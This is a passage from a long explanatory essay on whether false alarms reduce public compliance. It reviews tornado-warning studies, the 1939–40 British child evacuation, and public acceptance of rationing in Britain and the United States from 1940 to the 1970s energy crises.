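Trainor and colleagues tried to fill that gap by phoning households within about a month of 17 tornado events between 2008 and 2010 and asking whether anyone had acted to protect themselves, their family or their property. The odds of having acted were about 2 per cent lower for each extra percentage point in the county's official false alarm ratio. If 60 per cent of people responded in one county, about 55 per cent would respond in an otherwise similar county where the ratio was ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell more than twice as steeply. Having no family emergency plan was associated with about the same drop in the odds of acting as a false alarm ratio nearly 40 points higher.

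The sample of 804 people makes that result look stronger than it is. The ratio varied only by county, so the study in effect compares 17 places. The analysis also does not account for storm strength, although the events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes one step below the top of the damage scale. Finally, each county's ratio included the year of the event itself. If the warning people were asked about was a false alarm, it raised the county's ratio slightly and probably also gave residents less reason to take shelter. This could produce a link between false alarms and inaction even if nobody had lost faith in warnings.

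People's impressions of how common false alarms were did not predict their behaviour in that study, but Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that such impressions mattered a good deal. In their large regional survey, people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. Comparing the answers with official records of warnings and tornadoes, the researchers found that people's impressions partly reflected the real record but also varied with their knowledge and demographic characteristics.

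This is the fullest account of how a cry-wolf effect might work, since it links the false alarm record to people's impression of that record, then to their trust in warnings, and finally to what they say they would do. But all of these links are correlations, and the last one concerns a hypothetical storm. People may say they would ignore a warning that they would heed if a tornado were actually coming.

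Lim and colleagues surveyed the most people, 4,162 in four surveys across the southeastern United States, and found no cry-wolf effect. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impressions did not track the official ratio. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

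People who thought false alarms were more common were readier to take shelter, and so were people who thought alerts were more accurate. These findings seem contradictory, since a warning system with many false alarms is not very accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely remember more warnings, both those that came true and those that didn't, and are also readier to take shelter. If so, a survey question about how often false alarms happen partly measures how much attention people pay, which would make it a poor test of whether false alarms discourage them from taking shelter.

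The null result for official ratios also calls for some caution, because unmeasured differences between counties can hide a cry-wolf effect as easily as they can create one. For instance, people in a county with a long history of severe weather might have lived through many false alarms and still have learned to go straight to the basement.

### Evacuation orders and warning fatigue

An unnecessary evacuation should put people off more than an unnecessary half-hour in the basement, because evacuating is a much bigger burden. People have to pay for travel and lodging, and they worry about road accidents and looting. The best-known study of the question, Dow and Cutter's *Crying wolf* (1998), looked at how people respond to repeated hurricane evacuation orders. Trainor and colleagues cite it among several studies in which false alarms did not significantly affect decisions about later disasters.

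LeClerc also reports, citing Dow and Cutter, that residents preferred to go by their own tolerance for risk and were bothered less by false alarms than by the feeling that official warnings did not account for their circumstances. He also cites Baker's 1991 analysis of field data on hurricane evacuees, which suggests that most people who leave unnecessarily will leave again in a later emergency.

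Other field research, which LeClerc also reviews, often finds that false alarms are a factor in residents' decisions to stay. The findings are compatible if most people leave again and a minority stays and blames the last false alarm. It is hard to know how far to believe that explanation, because people who stayed to guard the house or couldn't afford a motel may give it as a more respectable reason.

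High refusal rates also leave it unclear whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, about 40 per cent of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders, despite a warning of "certain death". As Superstorm Sandy approached in 2012, about two-thirds of residents in some of New York's most exposed districts stayed. People have many reasons for staying, so we can't tell from these figures how many would have left if earlier warnings had been more accurate.

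In Australia the discussion is mostly about warning fatigue, the idea that people grow tired of hearing about a danger that does not arrive. Garry Cook, a scientist at the national research agency CSIRO, told a 2010 bushfire conference that managing the cry-wolf effect should be one of three main priorities for reducing the remaining risk. Mackie, who reviewed the research a year later, found much disagreement about whether warning fatigue exists. Some writers denied that it exists but also described its symptoms. For example, a 1996 paper said that there was little evidence for warning fatigue, but also that repeated cyclone warnings can make people inattentive and complacent.

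False alarms are hard to count for bushfires. Authorities usually issue warnings before there is a fire, because the weather is hot, dry and windy and there is plenty to burn. If no fire starts that day, the forecast of dangerous conditions may still have been correct. But most people would say that a family who packed the car and drove to a relative's house had a false alarm.

Observers can also easily mistake a response for apathy. People who receive a bushfire warning tend to check the wind and the horizon, and to ask their neighbours. Mackie reports that even people who carry on with their normal routine have usually paid attention to the warning. Counting the cars leaving town would miss most of these responses.

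People can get tired of warnings even when all of them are correct. US authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts, which appear on mobile phones like text messages, in the system's first decade. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that someone who gets too many alerts about missing people may turn them off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. That person may still trust the weather service completely, so a survey about trust would not detect the problem. For tornado warnings, though, Lim and colleagues found that people in counties with more warnings were no less likely to act, which is evidence against simple fatigue.

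### Why the results conflict

The studies use the same vocabulary for different measurements.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Set by the researchers | Decisions to salt roads | Slightly less compliance at the highest ratio |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Set by the researchers | Offers for protection | 8% lower after a warning |
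| Simmons and Sutter | Official local ratio | Deaths and injuries | Considerably more |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Action people remembered taking | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's impressions | Action people remembered taking | No clear difference |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | Intended action | Less, through lower trust |
| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Protective action | No difference |
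| Lim and colleagues | People's impressions | Protective action | More action |

Experiments in which researchers decided who would get false alarms have the most consistent results. Results are much less consistent in studies that use official false alarm ratios or people's impressions of how often alarms are false. These two measures capture different things. They were unrelated in Lim and colleagues' surveys and only weakly related in Trainor and colleagues', so studies using different measures can disagree without either being wrong.

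The official false alarm ratio is also a crude measure of what people have experienced. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. A family may remember a correct warning as a false alarm if the tornado landed several miles from their house. They may also be glad they went downstairs during a violent storm that brought down trees but produced no tornado, even though that warning officially counts as false. This kind of mismatch usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is, which is one reason to be cautious about Lim and colleagues' null result.

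The studies differ just as much in the outcomes they measure. Stated intentions are easy to collect but may overstate the damage false alarms do, because people who distrust the weather service can ignore a hypothetical warning without risk. In a real emergency, they also look outside and see what their neighbours are doing. Recollections of real behaviour are better evidence, but tornado survivors may remember acting more sensibly than they did.

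People may also react in opposite directions to the same false alarms. In Carnation, the town below the dam, some residents learned from the repeated sirens to wait for confirmation. The director of the senior centre told Nautilus that her organisation now understands the evacuation procedure better and is more prepared. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, says that false alarms have made some communities less vigilant and others hypervigilant. If a survey averaged such reactions, it could show no effect in a town where false alarms had changed nearly everybody's behaviour. The type of hazard probably matters too. Lim doubts that people used to tornado warnings are a good guide to how a town would respond to the threat of an unprecedented dam breach.

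The experiments are the best evidence on whether a cry-wolf effect exists, because the false alarms could not have been a sign of some other difference between the groups, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a real storm. Simmons and Sutter's estimate concerns real storms and is much larger, but it is also much more likely to be distorted by hidden differences between places. False alarms probably do reduce response to weather warnings, usually by a modest amount, but a false alarm ratio of about 75 per cent probably has not led Americans in general to ignore tornado warnings.

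### Sheltering from a storm and accepting a restriction

These studies measured brief acts of self-protection, such as going to the basement or paying for cover against a bad season, not whether people accept restrictions. None asked the students whether the town should be allowed to make salting compulsory, or asked tornado survivors whether they would vote for a politician who favored compulsory measures.

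Mandatory evacuation orders are the closest thing to a restriction in this research, but the evidence on them covers whether people left, not whether they thought the order was justified.

It is unclear whether earlier false alarms would reduce acceptance of restrictions more or less than they reduce responses to weather warnings. A mistaken restriction usually imposes a much larger burden than an unnecessary trip to the basement, so under the cost-loss rule people should want a higher probability of danger before accepting a restriction. They also have far fewer chances to judge the authority's record. Someone in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year from the same weather service, while a government may order a blackout or close schools once in a generation.

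## What happened in Britain when the bombing expected in 1939 did not come?

In September 1939 the British government closed schools in the big cities and moved almost one and a half million people, for fear of air raids that did not come that winter. In spring 1940, with London still unbombed, it asked parents to sign up for a second evacuation. Their response is a fairly direct test of whether a warning that does not come true makes people less likely to accept the next measure. Because the bombers arrived that autumn, there is also some evidence on whether that reluctance lasted.

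Titmuss had free access to official documents for *Problems of Social Policy* (1950) and used local authorities' counts of evacuees. *Evacuation and Social Policy During the Second World War* (1998) reports that some later historians think he exaggerated how far evacuation changed official attitudes to poverty. That criticism is a reason to treat his explanations more cautiously than his counts, which it does not concern.

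### Forecasting 600,000 deaths

The Air Staff's figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs was based on raids on London. According to *The Expected Attack*, Titmuss's opening chapter, German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain during the whole First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. In London, the ratio was 52 for the night raids of 1917–18 and 121 for the two daytime raids. The Air Staff intended its figure for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

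The estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs stayed the same for years while the expected tonnage rose. The worst German raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence, warned of 75 tons a day. By 1937 the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day. It started from 1,710 German bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day, subtracted a third for attacks on France, and made further deductions for bad weather, British fighters and forced landings. It also thought the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

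In the same year, officials studying compensation assumed that the attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Those totals match 600 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties a ton. Air raids killed about 60,000 people in Britain during the whole war.

The forecasters tended to pick the more alarming of the figures they had. They applied a ratio meant for places like London to the whole expected tonnage. They estimated property damage at £35,000 a ton, the figure for the last and worst year of First World War raids, rather than the war's average of £14,250. The Air Raid Precautions Department used 72 casualties a ton rather than 50, based on a few raids on Barcelona in March 1938. There was a case for each choice, since bombs had improved and London was the most likely target.

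The public saw few of these calculations, because the Cabinet restricted information about wartime plans until after the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Britain came close to war with Germany. But people had heard Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, tell Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In June 1939 the Air Raid Defence League estimated in a pamphlet that 3,000 tons of bombs on crowded districts might cause at least 200,000 casualties, or about 67 a ton, well above the Air Staff's figure. Titmuss thinks that officials and the public expected much the same kind of war.

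### The measures of September 1939

The government prepared for bombing on the scale forecast. By the end of 1937 it had stored 19.5 million filter containers for gas masks. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. When war began, hospitals discharged about 140,000 patients and set aside about 195,000 beds for air raid casualties. About 440 London school nurses waited in hospitals and first aid posts for the wounded.

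Officials had also expected panic. In the year before Munich, London's police commissioner had asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the crowds expected to flee the city. The government arranged transport for about four million people, but fewer than 1.5 million used it. Another two million left the cities without official help. Many families declined to go even when the alarm was at its height. In London, 49 per cent of schoolchildren went with the official scheme, and in Birmingham only 25 per cent did.

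### The winter without bombers

Criticism began before anyone had good grounds for calling the alarm false. By 16 September, less than a fortnight after war broke out, newspapers were claiming to expose air raid precautions as a "colossal ramp", or swindle. Five days into the war, ministers had already decided to exclude mothers from any later evacuation scheme, mainly because of reports about the condition and behaviour of women evacuated from Liverpool. In the autumn they reversed fifteen years of planning by deciding that no further evacuation should start until raids had begun, although the Air Staff had not lowered its estimate of the danger.

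In October the government began charging parents for their evacuated children's board. In November, as *Evacuation and the Social Services* recounts, it announced that some city schools would reopen and launched a publicity campaign asking parents not to bring their children home. Fewer people carried their gas masks. By December the Home Secretary was asking the Cabinet for measures to counter a "spirit of false optimism".

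When local authorities first counted the evacuees on 8 January 1940, 88 per cent of the mothers and accompanied children had gone home, as had 45 per cent of the unaccompanied schoolchildren. The return continued more slowly after that. In England and Wales, 420,000 unaccompanied schoolchildren were still away in January, 347,000 at the end of March and an estimated 254,000 in May, about a third of those who had left.

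Civil defence was shrinking too. In January 1940 the casualty scheme had 145,000 hospital beds, 50,000 fewer than at the start of the war. Full-time civil defence staff numbered about 195,000 in December 1939, compared with the 413,000 posts planned that January. This comparison exaggerates the fall because not all the planned posts had been filled, but Titmuss does describe a steady loss of workers. Public opinion was only part of the reason. The Treasury had told every department on 28 September to practise the strictest economy, and civilian patients needed hospital beds.

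The blackout did visible harm. In the last four months of 1939, road accidents killed over 1,700 more people than usual for the time of year, most of them pedestrians. If the blackout caused even a fraction of these deaths, it killed more British civilians that autumn than German bombs did. People could want the streetlights back without doubting the Air Staff's warnings, because the blackout had done more harm than they expected.

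### Why families went home

By January 1940, mothers evacuated with young children had gone home at about twice the rate of children sent alone. Both groups' families knew that no bombers had come, so disbelief in the danger alone does not explain the difference. Mothers could leave when they chose, whereas a child sent alone had to wait for a parent. Mothers also had to live as uninvited guests in a billet, a lodging in a stranger's house for which the government paid. A school inspector in Devon compared this to "being cooped up in part of a house". A report from Hertfordshire described a mother who took the workmen's train to London once a week to give her child a proper bath.

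Distance also mattered. By January, 35 per cent of the London children sent to nearby Hertfordshire had returned, but only 19 per cent of those sent to Somerset. Parents with children in Somerset had no obvious reason to be more afraid of bombs, but visiting a child there was expensive, and the railways had abolished cheap day returns for long journeys when the war began.

The charge for board probably led some parents to bring their children home. The War Cabinet expected "a great increase" in returns when it approved the charge, and Titmuss thinks the charge was decisive for some families. But it can't have started the returns, because the government was already receiving reports of large numbers going home before collection began on 28 October. The charge also wasn't heavy for everyone. The standard rate was 6 shillings a week, but after means tests a quarter of the children's parents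 owed nothing, and the average collected was 2 shillings and 3 pence.

Closed schools are a less convincing explanation for the children's return, because the closed schools were in the cities. By the end of December more than a million city children had no schooling. This should have encouraged parents to leave evacuated children where they were, which is why the government hesitated to reopen the schools. Poor schools in the countryside, especially for older pupils, gave some parents a reason to fetch their children. But many children came home to no school at all, so their families must have had strong reasons for wanting them back.

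Perceived danger had some effect on whether evacuated children stayed away. London, which everyone expected to be the main target, still had 66 per cent of its unaccompanied schoolchildren away in January, while Dundee had 21 per cent. But fear of bombing does not explain all the differences between places. Children returned to the poor districts of East London at a higher rate than to the richer West, although the East End was no safer.

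Titmuss gives most weight to the strength of family ties and to friction between people of different classes living in the same house. He also counted at least 229 studies of evacuation, and says they agree that people would not accept the disruption of billeting without air attacks. On this view, families left because of both the burdens of billeting and the lack of bombing. A family might have endured a miserable billet if bombs had been falling at home, or stayed in a pleasant one even though there was no bombing.

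A family that went home for these reasons may still have trusted the government's warnings. They may have found evacuation worse than they had expected and the danger, for the moment, smaller. What parents did when the government asked again is a better test of a cry-wolf effect.

### The second scheme

The government announced its new scheme, plan 4, on 15 February 1940. It covered 670,000 schoolchildren and no mothers, and the trains would run only once air raids had become serious. Nurses and doctors would examine every child before departure, because householders had complained about the condition of many evacuees who arrived in 1939. The scheme included more hostels for children who were hard to place and more money for people who took in older children. An advisory committee almost unanimously favoured making evacuation compulsory, but the government kept it voluntary. It asked parents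 to register in advance and sign an undertaking not to bring their children back before the whole party returned.

During March and April officials promoted the scheme in the press and on the radio and distributed nine million leaflets. By 25 April parents had registered 118,000 children, less than a fifth of the number planned for. In the London area the share was below a tenth. Another 375,000 parents had refused, and 882,000 had not replied. If each refusal or missing reply concerned about one child, parents had registered roughly 9 per cent of the children. Food rationing had begun, and Germany had invaded Norway and Denmark a fortnight earlier, so parents had plenty of evidence that the war was real.

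This was a steep fall from 1939, when about half of London's schoolchildren had been evacuated, though the two figures are not really comparable. Titmuss says the government's warnings of air attack did little to change people's behaviour, which is consistent with a cry-wolf effect.

In April 1940 parents had to make a promise about a future emergency, rather than decide whether to send their children away that weekend, as they had in 1939. Because the trains would not run until serious raids had begun, parents could postpone the decision at little apparent risk, and Titmuss suggests that many assumed the government would have to help them anyway if bombs fell. Having to promise not to fetch their children home may have deterred others. Families whose children were still in the country presumably had no need to register, so the campaign was aimed mostly at people who had refused evacuation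 once or had tried it and given up.

Titmuss thinks the main reason for low registration was the experience of the first evacuation. He writes that people did not yet know what a bomber could do, but many knew what it was like to split up a family. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the published totals do not separate families who had gone away in 1939 from families who had stayed at home. Both groups had lived through the failed alarm, but only those who had gone away had learned what evacuation was like, so low registration among those who had stayed would point towards disbelief in the warnings.

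War had also seemed imminent during the Munich crisis of 1938 and then did not come, yet almost one and a half million people left under the official evacuation scheme a year later. Titmuss implies that the public reacted even more strongly in 1938, so the response may have weakened with each alarm. But it had not collapsed after one false alarm, when few people had yet spent a winter in a billet.

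### When the danger arrived

In June 1940, as the French army collapsed, the government began evacuating children under plan 4 without waiting for raids. Between 13 and 18 June, according to *The Encircling Front*, nearly 100,000 schoolchildren left London and the Thames-side areas. This was more than a third of the number planned for the London area, where parents had registered fewer than a tenth seven weeks earlier.

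Parents also rushed to send their children overseas. A board set up to arrange this received about 211,000 applications in two weeks, although it had not tried to persuade anyone and did not guarantee the children's safety. Many parents were still willing to part with their children when they thought danger was close, but the danger they now feared was invasion. Titmuss points out that a family might prefer to face bombs together and still not want its children to be there when an army landed. The rush therefore doesn't prove that people believed the air raid forecasts again.

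The bombing of London began on 7 September 1940. That month about 20,500 unaccompanied schoolchildren left the London area in official parties, but in December only 760 did, as Titmuss reports in *Evacuation: Second Movement*. Over the following year the total was close to 60,000, just 15 per cent of the number who had left in 1939, before any bombs fell.

Titmuss found that resistance to evacuation hardened as people got used to raids and shelters. They had also learned that the danger, though terrible, was much smaller than forecast. By late 1941 raids had killed about 20,000 people in London, or roughly one in 450 of the prewar population. Distrust of warnings cannot explain the resistance, because Londoners already knew about the bombing without being warned.

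Many families left without joining an official party. From June 1940 the government offered some mothers free travel and a lodging allowance if they found their own place to stay, and it later extended the offer to many more people and places. Counts of children in official parties therefore leave out many of the people who left with government help.

| Period | Danger at the time | People who left with government help |
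|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Raids expected at once | About 1,450,000 |
| September 1940 to December 1941 | Heavy bombing | About 1,250,000, of whom 850,000 found their own lodgings |
| July to September 1944 | Flying bombs | Nearly 1,000,000, of whom 552,000 found their own lodgings |

The totals show that large numbers of people would still accept official help to leave, particularly if they could choose where to go and whom to live with. They do not show that people responded as quickly the second time, because the 1939 evacuees left within a few days, while those in the next row left over sixteen months. People did respond quickly in 1944, when flying bombs began to hit London. Nearly a million left with government help in about two months, according to *Evacuation: The Last Phase*. Many were on their way home by the autumn, while rockets were still falling and the government was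 pleading with them to stay away.

It is harder to say whether people would have accepted compulsory evacuation. Ministers spent the autumn of 1940 looking for a practical way to force parents to send their children out of London, and gave up in December because they could not find one. They introduced only a power to remove children whose health was suffering because of the raids. The authorities used it for 470 children in 1941.

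### The households that took evacuees in

Rural householders faced something closer to a restriction, because local authorities could compel them to take in children, though the authorities seldom used this power.

By spring 1940 many householders were tired of housing evacuated children. In April a Ministry of Health regional officer reported that their areas were "not far removed from open revolt". Only one in fifty of the households approached would promise to take children under plan 4, and many of these were already looking after some. The absence of raids on London caused some of the resentment, but people also complained that the government paid them too little, that children had arrived dirty and badly clothed, and that some parents were saving money at their expense. In other cases householders were willing to help, but the authorities could not find enough of them. The National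 Archives' *The evacuation of September 1939* records that about 8,000 children hoping to join their school parties waited months because nobody could provide billets.

In February 1941, five months after the bombing of London began, the reception areas of England and Wales held about 1.3 million evacuees, more than twice as many as in January 1940. Titmuss found little resentment, probably partly because the government had raised the allowances for older children and more evacuees were now staying with people they had chosen. By early 1942 the raids had died down, and opinion in the same areas strongly favoured ending the evacuation scheme. The government kept it going, partly because it feared heavier bombing and new secret weapons, but could not discuss those fears in public.

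## Do people accept rationing when they doubt the shortage?

British shoppers first had to show ration books on 8 January 1940, when the expected bombing had still not come. People were losing patience with the blackout and evacuation, and local authorities made their first count that day of evacuees who had gone home. Yet a majority of people polled had approved of rationing.

Rationing limits what each household may buy, but unlike the blackout it also gives people something, because it stops richer or earlier shoppers from clearing the shelves. Someone who doubts the official account of a shortage may therefore still want rationing, particularly if they blame shopkeepers or oil companies.

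| | Britain, food, 1940 | US, petrol, 1942 | Britain, bread, 1946 | US, energy, 1973–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official prediction | War would cut food imports | The country would run out of rubber | Grain would run short | Oil and gas would run out |
| Public belief | Most people thought rationing necessary | Unclear, but part of Congress wanted a delay | Critics doubted the official reason | Many thought the shortage contrived |
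| Restriction | Rations of a few foods, then more | Petrol coupons nationwide | Bread rations | Only a standby plan for petrol |
| Reception | Hostile press, supportive public | Rationing lasted until 1945 | Protests, but shoppers obeyed | The House rejected one plan and let another stand |
| Polls or evasion | 60% approved, 28% did not | A widely tolerated black market | Disputed figures for flour saved | 73% preferred rationing to higher prices |

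### Food in wartime Britain

Britain imported most of its food, and German submarines and mines had been sinking merchant ships since September 1939. The threat to food supplies was therefore already visible, while air attack was still a forecast. When W. S. Morrison, the minister responsible for food, announced on 1 November that rationing was coming, newspapers attacked the plan, but many shoppers disagreed. The Independent quotes a Liverpool housewife who wished the government would get on with it so that she could "go into a shop and get what I was allowed". A cleaner in Dorking was sure her grocer was profiteering.

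Before rationing began, a poll by the British Institute of Public Opinion found 60 per cent in favour of the proposed system, 28 per cent against and 12 per cent neutral. Eleanor Rathbone, an independent MP, cited the poll in a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, when she asked the government to ration more goods. Most respondents supported a measure that much of the press opposed, but they had not yet experienced it.

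Experience seems to have made rationing more popular. The government began rationing bacon or ham, butter and sugar in January 1940, and added meat in March. Norman Longmate, a historian of the home front, writes that women who remembered the queues and unfilled coupons of the First World War dreaded a repeat, but found the system better than they had expected. In a later government report, reproduced by MOI Digital, an archive of Ministry of Information papers, 91 per cent of 2,530 housewives surveyed approved of rationing and 4 per cent disapproved or had criticisms. MOI Digital dates the report's surveys to between December 1941 and October 1943. By then people had lived through the Blitz and two years of heavy shipping losses, so the figure is not evidence of how they felt when rationing began.

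Shipping losses and fairness could both explain the support, but the surveys offer more direct evidence for fairness. Most people were reasonably satisfied that the scheme was fair, and the few who wanted it stricter disagreed on how. MOI Digital records that when interviewers asked which food schemes should continue after the war, 82 per cent wanted to keep price control, but only 49 per cent wanted to keep rationing and 36 per cent wanted it to end. People seem to have valued protection from high prices for its own sake, while many saw rationing as a wartime measure.

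Support was weaker for rationing fuel. In another wartime survey at MOI Digital, 93 per cent had heard of the fuel shortage, but 54 per cent approved of rationing as a way of dealing with it and 35 per cent disapproved. The question suggests that these people were judging a scheme that did not yet exist. If so, the 54 per cent is better compared with the 60 per cent who approved of food rationing before it began than with the 91 per cent reported above, and the difference is small.

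The Home Intelligence Division's *Results of a survey by the British Institute of Public Opinion* (1942) notes that people with higher incomes were happier with wartime arrangements for transport, petrol, fuel and food than people with lower incomes. There was also a black market, and someone could approve of rationing in a survey but still buy extra butter illegally. In *Half the Battle*, Mackay (2002) describes how Angus Calder's *The People's War* drew attention to the black market, looting and evasion of billeting, and how later historians used such behaviour to question the idea of a united country. Mackay thinks they overcorrected.

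### Petrol and rubber in the United States

Japanese conquests in 1942 cut off America's rubber supply, and the quickest way to save tyres was to make people drive less. The government had been rationing petrol in seventeen eastern states since May, and it now decided to ration it nationwide. American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas* points out that much of the country had no petrol shortage. Drivers in an oil-producing state could see that the pumps were full, so they had to believe in the rubber shortage to accept petrol rationing.

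On 6 August, President Roosevelt appointed a committee of outsiders to make the case. The financier Bernard Baruch led it, and the other members were two university presidents, James Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Five weeks later it delivered the *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942). When some members of Congress demanded that nationwide rationing be postponed, Roosevelt responded with a letter that The New York Times printed. He called rationing a "rubber conservation measure" and quoted the committee's finding that the situation was "so dangerous" that the country had to act immediately. Rationing went nationwide on 1 December.

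The committee let Roosevelt rely on someone other than his own officials, but it evidently did not satisfy everyone in Congress. Congressional opposition is imperfect evidence of public doubt, because politicians from oil-producing areas had local interests to protect whether or not their voters believed in the rubber shortage.

Drivers evaded the rules. *The Black Market* (2009), an article on a blog about the history of the car, says that consumers, dealers and distributors all gave the illegal trade in petrol their "tacit approval". It links this to rising wages and a renewed appetite for driving after the Depression, so people may have cheated because they had money and wanted to drive, rather than because they disbelieved Baruch.

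The Office of Price Administration, which ran rationing, responded with persuasion and policing. A later post with the same title, *The Black Market* (2015), describes a 1944 publicity campaign against "black gasoline", for which an oil industry council paid for $500,000 of newspaper advertisements. Chester Bowles, who ran the campaign, spoke of saving soldiers' lives rather than tyres. The office also asked drivers to sign their coupons, and it put serial numbers on some coupons to make stolen and forged ones easier to trace. Despite the cheating, gasoline rationing lasted until 15 August 1945, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should We Continue Rationing Gasoline After the War?*.

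### Bread in peacetime Britain

Britain did not ration bread during the war. CooksInfo, a food encyclopedia, quotes Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska, a historian of austerity, who explains that bread and potatoes were meant to be a freely available "filler" that provided cheap energy and prevented hunger. Churchill also feared that rationing bread would damage morale. In July 1946, a year after victory, the Labour government rationed bread, one of the foods that had made the other limits easier to bear.

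Officials justified rationing by citing a shortage of grain, much of it abroad. In April, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Britain's Food Crisis Nears Bread Rationing* (1946), a New Zealand newspaper report, mentioned the danger of famine in India if shipments fell. Herbert Morrison, a senior minister, then agreed in Washington that Britain would give up 200,000 tons of supplies, about two weeks' worth.

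In Hansard's *Bread Rationing Order*, an opponent pointed out that the government expected rationing to save at most 7 per cent of consumption. Over the five weeks in question, this came to about 40,000 tons, or less than three days' supply. He could not believe that this "petty saving" was the government's true reason and looked for another. The government had also been slow to publish its evidence, and the Spectator (1946) thought that John Strachey, the food minister, should have produced his figures on the shortage when he first announced rationing.

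Other opponents objected because the war was over. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1946) records a petition from 4,152 residents of Ware and the surrounding district, who said that they had "cheerfully borne" rationing in wartime but that bread rationing in peace was "an unnecessary infliction". They did not complain that the state's earlier warnings had been false, though people who sign petitions are not a fair sample.

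Shoppers still obeyed. Time magazine reported that "rebellious" housewives and bakers had submitted, and that Labour had won that month's by-elections by a smaller margin after the Conservatives campaigned on bread. Zweiniger-Bargielowska has argued more broadly that resentment of austerity helped the Conservatives recover after 1945. If so, austerity hurt Labour politically even where people followed the rules.

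After three weeks, Strachey claimed that rationing had saved 109,000 tons of flour, or about 33 per cent, rather than the expected 7 per cent. According to The Spectator's *Bread Again* (1946), bakers replied that his figure counted only flour allocated in those weeks, and that bakers, traders and housewives had stocked up beforehand. Deliveries would fall while people used up their stocks, which would look like a saving even if everyone ate as much bread as before.

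The reasons for keeping bread rationing changed as it went on. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Bread Rationing* (1946) reported that in October Strachey saw no immediate prospect of ending it, because of a bad British harvest and transport problems in North America. In a later official memorandum, held at The National Archives, the writer considered whether abolishing rationing would offend American opinion and endanger Marshall aid, the US programme for rebuilding Europe, but thought a proper explanation would deal with the problem. The memorandum gives some support to people who suspected that ministers had diplomatic reasons for rationing as well as a shortage of flour. But the United States did not propose Marshall aid until 1947, so the memorandum isn't evidence of why the government started rationing in 1946. The scheme ended in July 1948.

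### The American energy crises

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States. *The Impact of the 1973-1974 Oil Embargo on the American Household* (Murray, Minor and colleagues, 1974) reports weekly surveys of a small national sample that winter, which tracked opinion as petrol ran short. By February, 56 per cent of households with cars reported trouble getting petrol in the past month, more than three times the share in November.

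Few people thought petrol rationing necessary, but 73 per cent preferred rationing with petrol at 50 cents a gallon to plans that involved higher prices. Opposition to rationing grew in early January, when senior officials were speaking against it, then steadily declined as the shortage spread. By February, people who had had trouble buying petrol were more likely than others to favour rationing, which had not been the case in December or January.

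The same winter also included something close to a false alarm. The government had publicised fears of unheated homes, but fewer than 3 per cent of homeowners who used heating oil reported trouble with their last purchase. Households may have averted part of the danger, since the typical one had turned its thermostat down from 70 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. As winter passed, fewer people expected trouble with heating fuel, but support for petrol rationing still grew, presumably because drivers judged the petrol shortage by the queues.

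Drivers could queue for fuel and still think the shortage was a fraud. In *Public Opinion About Energy*, Farhar, Weis and colleagues (1979) reviewed 115 surveys from 1973 to 1978. In national polls, the share who thought the shortage contrived fell from about 75 per cent in early 1974 to about 40 per cent in late 1977, while the share who thought it real rose from 18 to 56 per cent. Those polls asked different questions, but when the polling company Roper repeated one question, the share who said there had never been a real oil shortage also fell, from over half in 1974 to about a third in 1977.

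Disbelief was therefore strongest when petrol was hardest to buy, and the same thing happened in 1979. *Is the Energy Crisis Real?* (Shames, 1981), an article by an analyst at Congress's audit office, reports that about half of Americans had thought the fuel shortage was a hoax since 1977. Suspicion grew during the petrol shortage of summer 1979, which most people believed oil companies had engineered to raise prices. Yet by that August, 73 per cent agreed that "the energy crisis is real", according to *Space Solar Power Review* (1982). These results are compatible if people believed that the country had a long-term energy problem but that the companies had deliberately caused the queues.

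It is unclear how much disbelief affected behaviour. Farhar and colleagues found no clear evidence that belief in the crisis led people to save energy. Murray and colleagues found that people who considered the shortage an important national problem were somewhat more likely to cut their driving, but someone could believe the shortage was contrived and still consider it important. In 1979 polls that Shames cites, three-quarters of people said they would tolerate or willingly accept driving less if they were convinced that the shortage was real or that driving less would reduce dependence on foreign oil. That may be true, but it is also an easy answer to give a pollster, because it lets people who are reluctant to drive less object to the evidence instead.

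President Carter knew that people doubted the energy shortage when he spoke to the country in April 1977. In the speech as quoted by NRDC, an environmental group, he admitted that the queues of 1973 had gone and homes were warm again, but said oil and gas were "running out". The text at Today in Science History has him warning that the alternative to his proposals might be "a national catastrophe". He also predicted that, without profound changes, the world would want more oil than it could produce by the early 1980s. He had to convince people of a problem they could not see, which *National Energy Plan Message of the President* (Carter, 1977) called "an invisible crisis".

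*Public Perceptions of the Energy Problem*, a review of the polls in the magazine Resources, reports that the speech raised the share of people who thought the energy problem "very serious" by only three percentage points, to 44 per cent. In a poll after he announced his programme, about half thought there was no real shortage and about 60 per cent thought he was exaggerating. In another poll that year, 70 per cent agreed that oil companies had conspired to worsen shortages and raise prices. People seemed more willing to accept conservation if the government imposed it and shared the burden fairly, which for most of them meant not relying on prices.

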